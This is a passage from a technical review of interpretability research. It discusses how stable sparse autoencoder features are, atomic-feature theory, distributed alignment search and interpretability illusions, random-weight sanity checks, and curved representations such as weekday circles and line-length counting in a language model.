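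The mean was about 0.75, but few features were near the mean. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

These results look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the studies differ in several ways. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used a dictionary half the size, and studied the residual stream of GPT-2 instead of an MLP in Pythia. They checked one other difference by requiring one-to-one pairs, and this hardly changed which features matched. Dictionary size probably matters, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

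The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, and the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. However, an average over all tokens would not show whether an unstable feature matters a great deal in a few rare cases. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

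The unstable features did not reappear individually across seeds, but the directions that best summarised them as a group in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learn the same subspace each time but divide it differently. A later section describes an example in which features tile a curve.

They showed that this can happen with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover structure in that plane. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable features' subspace is not small. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the whole activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable features, and two subspaces of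 that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that this mechanism causes every unstable feature.

### Is the instability a failure of training?

An SAE can learn to reconstruct a model's activations accurately long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with full versions trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the full versions. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the full version's after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another training run would produce the same units.

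Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such SAEs will converge on the same features, given enough data, if four conditions hold. Both must have the same training objective, the data must represent the same distribution, training must get close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The last two conditions correspond to two explanations of seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the training loss, where training can stop short of the best solution. Better training could help if they are right, but not if Gerasimov and colleagues are right that several divisions of a subspace are equally good.

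When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The plateau fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out local optima as a cause, since more data may not remove them.

The type of SAE made a larger difference. The table shows some of the GPT-2 results. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths instead of using the penalty.

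| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, a tendency Paulo and Belrose also found, but it reconstructs the activations less well. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a dictionary, though there is good reason to doubt claims about a particular feature when it is unstable. To make dictionaries more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pool features from several runs, keep those that reappear most often and briefly train a new SAE from them. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance.

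### The case for atomic features

The strongest argument that SAEs can find units that belong to the model comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of atomic features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the strengths } z_i(x) \text{ above zero}$$

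Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $M$ is the total number of atoms and $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. The inputs must also be rich, meaning that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs and that the strengths within each combination vary freely.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary. No other dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. The theorem does not rule out a dictionary with more than $M$ entries and at least $K$ active features. This matters in practice because nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a real model.

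The nine coloured shapes can use one active feature where the six use two without contradicting the theorem, because that example violates the richness assumption. Blue and red never occur together, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strength. If a shape could be faintly blue but very square, no single combined feature could rebuild the activation exactly. Peng and colleagues make a similar point with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for both saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. Whether language models have atoms therefore depends partly on how freely the concepts in real text combine.

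Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common atoms, provided that its training loss is close to the minimum and that researchers have set the number of active features correctly. For a dictionary with $m$ entries, an atom is sure to appear if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

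where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, the sum covers all atoms less common than the $m$-th, and $C$ is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $n$-th most common atom falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of $m$. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

Under the theory, larger dictionaries recover a longer list of the same atoms, so the features of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. This prediction contradicts the usual picture of unstable features. Peng and colleagues tested it on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each convert a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in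 every larger dictionary, at the usual threshold of 0.7. Matching features by when they were active instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared between 26 and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually almost none. The overlap between SAEs is therefore not just a result of similar data.

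The most surprising prediction is that general features lost through splitting will return in large enough dictionaries. The table shows one case from the Gemini model. For each two-letter beginning, it gives the share of inputs on which the main "starts with a" feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

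Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing features to molecules. The smallest dictionary has room for one feature, which covers the whole family. The middle one has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains the general "a" direction, so the general feature is no longer needed for those inputs. The largest has room for both the general feature and the specific ones. In this account, splitting and absorption occur at intermediate dictionary sizes.

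But the researchers also varied the number of active features, allowing 32 in the small dictionaries and up to 128 in the largest. When they allowed the small dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the drop in the middle disappeared. They conclude that an overly strict limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the number of active features may matter more than the number of entries.

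### Do the two sides conflict?

Much of the evidence fits both views. Leask and colleagues showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features are active more often than unstable ones. The atomic theory predicts both results. It is also compatible with the low overlap between large dictionaries, because larger dictionaries contain more rare features. The 70% result concerns about 2,900 features, roughly 2% of the entries in the largest dictionary. It gives good reason to expect that common features persist, but provides little evidence about the rest.

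The Einstein example is also less of a problem for atomic features than it seems. Where one concept implies another, Peng and colleagues prove only that the SAE identifies when each feature is active. They don't prove that it recovers the feature's direction, because several sets of directions can then describe the same activations. A meta-SAE examines only directions, so it could find part of the "scientist" direction in the "Einstein" direction even if every good dictionary had a feature that was active only for Einstein.

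As dictionaries grow, Leask and colleagues expect more compound features, whereas Peng and colleagues expect compound features to split into their components. They may disagree because the GPT-2 dictionaries had about 35 to 44 active features per token at every size, while the dictionaries for the embedding models could use more as they grew. One test would be to retrain the large GPT-2 dictionaries with more active features per token and check whether "Einstein" still breaks down in the same way.

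Allowing more active features is unlikely to resolve this, however. In the TopK results above, going from 32 to 80 active features more than doubled the share of unstable features, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds when they raised this number. The theory requires the right number of active features, which no one knows for language models.

In their toy example of absorption, Chanin and colleagues gave every concept the same strength, so the general feature could switch off exactly when the specific one took over its share. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific concept can be stronger than the general one. If the specific feature then took over the general one's share, the general feature would need a negative strength, which an SAE does not allow. Which assumption better fits language models is an open empirical question, and the answer could differ between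 concepts.

The two sides differ most in what they studied. An embedding describes a whole text, while the residual stream at one token also carries information for predicting the next token and for later attention heads to copy. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. The available evidence on them is not encouraging, since Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger Gemma dictionaries, up to a million features. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the average could fall even if some lost general features had returned, as long as most of the added features were narrow and unreliable. But given this result, we shouldn't assume that a larger SAE for a language model has fewer gaps.

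Peng and colleagues also treat the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they break smaller dictionaries' features into molecules. This illustrates the idea reasonably well, but it can't show that those features are indivisible. Their comparison of the two embedding models provides better evidence. About 11,000 features in the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, were active on much the same texts as a feature in the Nemotron dictionary. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree on so many features by chance, although they may have learned them from similar text.

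### Judging a dictionary as a whole

Interpretability scores usually apply to one feature at a time, so a dictionary can score well on average and still be a poor set of units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose judging the whole set by whether it forms a basis of "atomic interpretable units". They list five requirements. Each feature should represent one concept, no two features should represent the same concept, every concept should have a feature, every feature should be used, and only a few features should be active on any input.

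Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if an explanation doesn't divide it further, whereas Peng and colleagues treat atoms as a property of the model's activations. For Zhang and Wang, the right concepts depend on the level of detail the researcher has chosen. If a dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts at that level, some concepts must share a feature or go missing, while one with more features than concepts must have duplicate or unused features. Their framework makes the choice of dictionary size explicit, but the researcher still has to choose.

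Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, with particular attention to dominant features, which contribute most to the total activation. A language model read a description of each feature and ranked three passages by how strongly they would activate it. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference is small but appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs. Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, 1.64 times as many as the average active feature in the median SAE. An average over all features gives no extra weight to the few that matter most in an explanation.

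Some near-duplicates write almost the same direction but are active in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but only 7 tokens activated both. Adding either direction to the model's activations in a set of test prompts raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount.

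The decoder directions of these two features have a cosine similarity of 0.74. If the features came from two different SAEs, comparing directions at the usual threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same feature, although they respond to different words. Reappearance rates based on directions alone can therefore overstate how well a feature's meaning carries over. Most of the persistent features in the embedding models also passed the test based on when they were active, so this problem doesn't explain their persistence. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only directions, so some of their stable features may be active on different tokens in different runs.

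## Units found by search: can the method create the structure?

Researchers find SAE features by searching for directions that reconstruct a model's activations. Other methods search for directions that change the model's output in a chosen way. Either kind of search could return a unit that scores well even though the model doesn't use it. Researchers can check for this by running the same search where there should be nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights.

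### Searching for the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. It requires a translation, $\tau$, from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that both respond to changes in the same way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

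$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $I \leftarrow i$ means setting part $I$ of the network to the value $i$. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then applying it to the algorithm.

Researchers test this with swaps, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a counterfactual input and copy the activations that supposedly hold a variable from that run into the original run. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

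Geiger and colleagues also introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where the variable is. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

The vectors $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the activations for the original and the counterfactual prompt, and the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the original activation's $k$ coordinates in the subspace spanned by these columns with the counterfactual's and leaves the rest unchanged. In one example, the original prompt asks for two months after April and the counterfactual for six months after October. If $R$ has captured the starting month, the model should answer "December" after the swap, because that is two months after October.

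DAS adjusts $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, without changing the network. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer, the token position and usually the size of the subspace, $k$, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns $k$.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1, and the proposed algorithm has one variable for each input. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so its two neurons are

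$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the original input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, which give $h_o = (-0.34, 0.94)$ and $h_c = (0.60, 1.28)$. Swapping the first variable should turn the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". But with $R = (0.94, 0.34)$, the coordinate is 0 in the original run and 1 in the counterfactual. The swap gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the answer is "true". The algorithm fails the test with neurons and passes it with directions.

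The same happened in a network trained to detect whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with 100% interchange accuracy. The best group of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%, where chance is 50%. Both figures are the best of three runs and were scored on the training data, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

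However, a perfect score doesn't establish what the variable means. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. They then searched inside that subspace and found it split almost perfectly (98%) into one part for each word, so BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. When they tried to split the equality subspace the same way, accuracy stayed at chance.

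They also ran DAS on untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure. The rise also means that, in a large enough space, the search can find random structure that improves its accuracy.

### A direction that works only when researchers patch it

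Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\mapsto\; 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies with the input. Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, the same as for the counterfactual input. The swap produces this output without changing $h_3$, by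 using the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to change $h_2$.

This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect object task to look for the direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer.

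| What they swapped at the last token | Fall in the logit difference | Swaps that made the model give the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

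A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the other name on average. In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. All the scores come from sentences with names and templates outside DAS's training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference.

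*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues point out that $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network, also fails the test. Part of $h_3$ is disconnected in the mathematical sense, because some combinations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel out at the output. Without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. A direction can therefore lose most of its effect in this test and still be the one the network uses.

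Wu and colleagues also read the MLP result differently. They think a direction that changes only 4% of the answers shows that the search found nothing, so there is no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components carry the position signal, so a single one can matter a great deal without flipping the answer. This dispute is about how to measure a direction's effect, not about the unit. The choice of measure also affects one of Wu and colleagues' own results. They trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and none of these directions changed any answers. Together, the two heads that the original circuit identified in that layer changed less than 20% of the answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. That may be right, but a head that supplies a third of the signal could also score zero when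 only flipped answers count.

The best evidence for an illusion comes from an experiment with random weights, which doesn't depend on the disputed test. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added the effect of the swap along that direction to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. A random MLP can't have learned to track the order of names, so finding such a direction in an MLP is not evidence that the MLP tracks that order.

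The control doesn't prove that the real MLP plays no part. The MLP could contain two subspaces that carry the position and normally cancel out, and a swap along only one of them would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They admit that calling a direction "illusory" assumes that components such as MLPs are the right boundaries for an explanation. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of $h_3$. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a token must pass through, and checking the result by other means.

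Dormant routes may also explain why edits to a model's factual knowledge succeed at so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, changing activations along the rest had practically no effect. An edit can apparently open a new route to the answer, whether or not the layer stored the old fact. Wu and colleagues criticise a different experiment on facts, which used DAS to find each direction and then tested it on the same pair of prompts it was trained on. Success on that pair might show only that some swap can produce the other answer.

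### When the search can use any function

A subspace is a fairly restrictive unit, because the search can only rotate the activations. Causal abstraction itself has no such restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions. The set of inputs must be countable, such as all finite texts. No two inputs may produce the same activations at any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. And the network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

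The assumptions suggest why this works. If every input produces a distinct activation, a complex enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and choose an activation that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network. A flexible probe raises the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues note that research on probes never settled how complex a probe should be.

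They tested this on the equality task, using reversible neural networks as maps. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This suggests that the two equalities are easiest to find in the early layers. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the equalities no longer seemed easier to find in the early ones. The network, task and measure were the same, so the more flexible unit accounts for the change. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy in an untrained network.

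Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the indirect object task had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, yet the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

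The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm, which stores the first object in the equality task, accuracy stayed around 50% even with the powerful maps. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were still too small.

Simpler maps were also enough for the trained models than for the untrained ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later on, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Interchange accuracy therefore seems informative if researchers also report the complexity of the map and the score on an untrained model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Their theorem doesn't apply if the search is restricted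 to rotations, but that restriction assumes that the model stores its variables in subspaces. It also doesn't prevent the illusion in MLPs, which came from a single direction.

Even a strict search may not single out one algorithm, since two different ones fitted the small XOR network of Méloux and colleagues perfectly.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

SAEs don't start from a proposed algorithm, so they can't be fitted to one in this way. But researchers usually judge them by how well they reconstruct activations and how interpretable their features are, and a poor dictionary might score well on both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the result as evidence that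 SAEs find features even where the model has learned nothing. An untrained transformer given real text still produces different activations for different words, so some of those features may reflect patterns in the text. An interpretable feature therefore isn't proof that the model learned the concept, though the result doesn't show that features from a trained model are equally uninformative about what it learned.

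Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline has random feature directions that never change (a frozen decoder). Another lets each direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third freezes the encoder, so random weights largely determine which tokens activate each feature. The table shows the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token.

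| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe must recognise a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most relevant feature, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it associates with the city. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

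The baselines "match" trained SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues claim, only if we choose the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the opposite is true of the decoder that could move slightly. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They learn something that the baselines lack, but it has only a weak effect on the usual scores. In layer 19, every SAE had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test was of little use for comparing them.

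None of the baselines is completely random. Each one trains at least part of the SAE, and the frozen directions in the table came from a distribution matched to the spread of the real activations. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length, which is a substantial change. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the learned component to about 0.3. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. However, the editing test also trains a mask to select which features to change, and this second search may compensate for a poor dictionary.

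They also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This fits the theory of atomic features, which guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms. Unlike concepts in real text, the artificial directions were active independently of one another. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

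These experiments show that good reconstruction and readable features don't prove that a dictionary contains the model's own units. They don't show that trained SAE features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

### Testing a unit on something it was not trained for

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares several units on the same models and tasks. In one part, each method must locate a given variable of an algorithm in the model, and its answer is scored using swaps. DAS did best, while SAE features did no better than neurons, which MIB defines as the coordinates of the activation vectors. Using the same tasks and measure rules out the most common reasons why studies of different units disagree. But DAS has an advantage because it trains on labelled swaps similar to those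 in the test, while SAEs train without information about the task. The ranking is therefore good evidence about which unit gives the most control over a variable that a researcher has already specified, but weaker evidence about which unit the model uses.

A more demanding test is to use the subspace for something the search did not optimise. Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on ordinary addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B, then swapped activations between tasks within the combined subspaces for the two answers. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February", because the 14th month is the second month of the next year. For all three kinds of question, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. No search had trained on swaps between tasks, so it is hard to see how DAS alone could have created this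 agreement. They also worked in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise. The result supports the claim that the tasks share a representation of the sum, but it doesn't establish that the subspaces have exactly the right boundaries, because Feucht and colleagues chose the size that scored best for each task.

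## Curves in activation space: calendars and line lengths

Models represent the weekdays and months in Feucht and colleagues' experiment in an unusual way. When researchers plot a model's average activations for the seven days of the week, the points form a rough circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A single SAE feature can't specify a day's position on the circle, because that takes two coordinates and the feature has only one strength on each token.

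### A circle among the SAE features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be two one-dimensional features if they vary independently, and dog breeds could be many if only one breed is present at a time. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and both are nonzero at most points.

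Engels and colleagues searched for such representations among SAE features. Two features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active almost everywhere on it, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. An SAE is more likely to learn many features that each cover part of the circle, with similar directions for neighbouring parts. So they grouped features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one produced a circle of weekdays, another a circle of months, and a third a similar arrangement of the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

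To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to map the activation at the weekday's token, reduced to its five main dimensions, to a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of the weekday. They then moved the point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

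Moving the point in the plane they had found through SAE features also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When they reused both planes in layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect. The SAE plane was apparently less specific to one layer.

Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their interventions support a weaker claim, that two coordinates are enough for the model to identify which day the prompt names. Intervening on the circle usually worked better than replacing all five main dimensions, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the five-dimension test left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it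 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama does not use the month circle to compute month sums.

### Seven points or a ring?

Drawing a circle through the points for the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, so the circle might represent time continuously.

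Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The researchers also had the model predict the hour of an event, such as a train's departure. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction that separates early from late, outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

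When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the line for one of the two days, so these prompts did not fill the gaps either. In ordinary web text, activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift caused by the preceding words.

An earlier study had moved activations smoothly around the circle in a late layer and found that the model's answers also changed smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues did this in layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They suggest that late layers look smooth because they are so close to the output. Part, but not all, of the stepped pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words themselves. They also point out that weekdays have only seven values,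 so a quantity such as colour may behave differently. But for weekdays, the continuous curve seems to add intermediate positions that the model doesn't use, so the larger unit can create apparent structure too.

### How a language model measures a line

A better candidate for a real curve comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word would not fit, but it receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

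In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how the model does this. In their main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. If the sentence instead calls for "tin", which fits, the model writes the word.

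The model first has to count characters. In the earliest layer, several attention heads attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens, so each head's output roughly estimates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies this estimate by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five such heads account for 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%. Each of the five first-layer heads adds a vector along a nearly straight line, and their sum traces a curve.

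The model then compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a second curve at the line breaks. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other. If both curves were plain circles, the attention score between a count $i$ and a line width $k$ would be

$$\text{score} \propto \cos\big(\omega\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character and $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset. The score peaks when $k = i + \varepsilon$, so the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With counts and widths on straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which just keeps rising as the count grows. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but the rotation is clear. Before it, the vectors for matching counts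 and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside the head, the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly above the count.

A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. The model combines several heads with different offsets to separate all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

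This account led to a successful prediction. Some of the heads that find the last line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols.

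### Ten features or one curve

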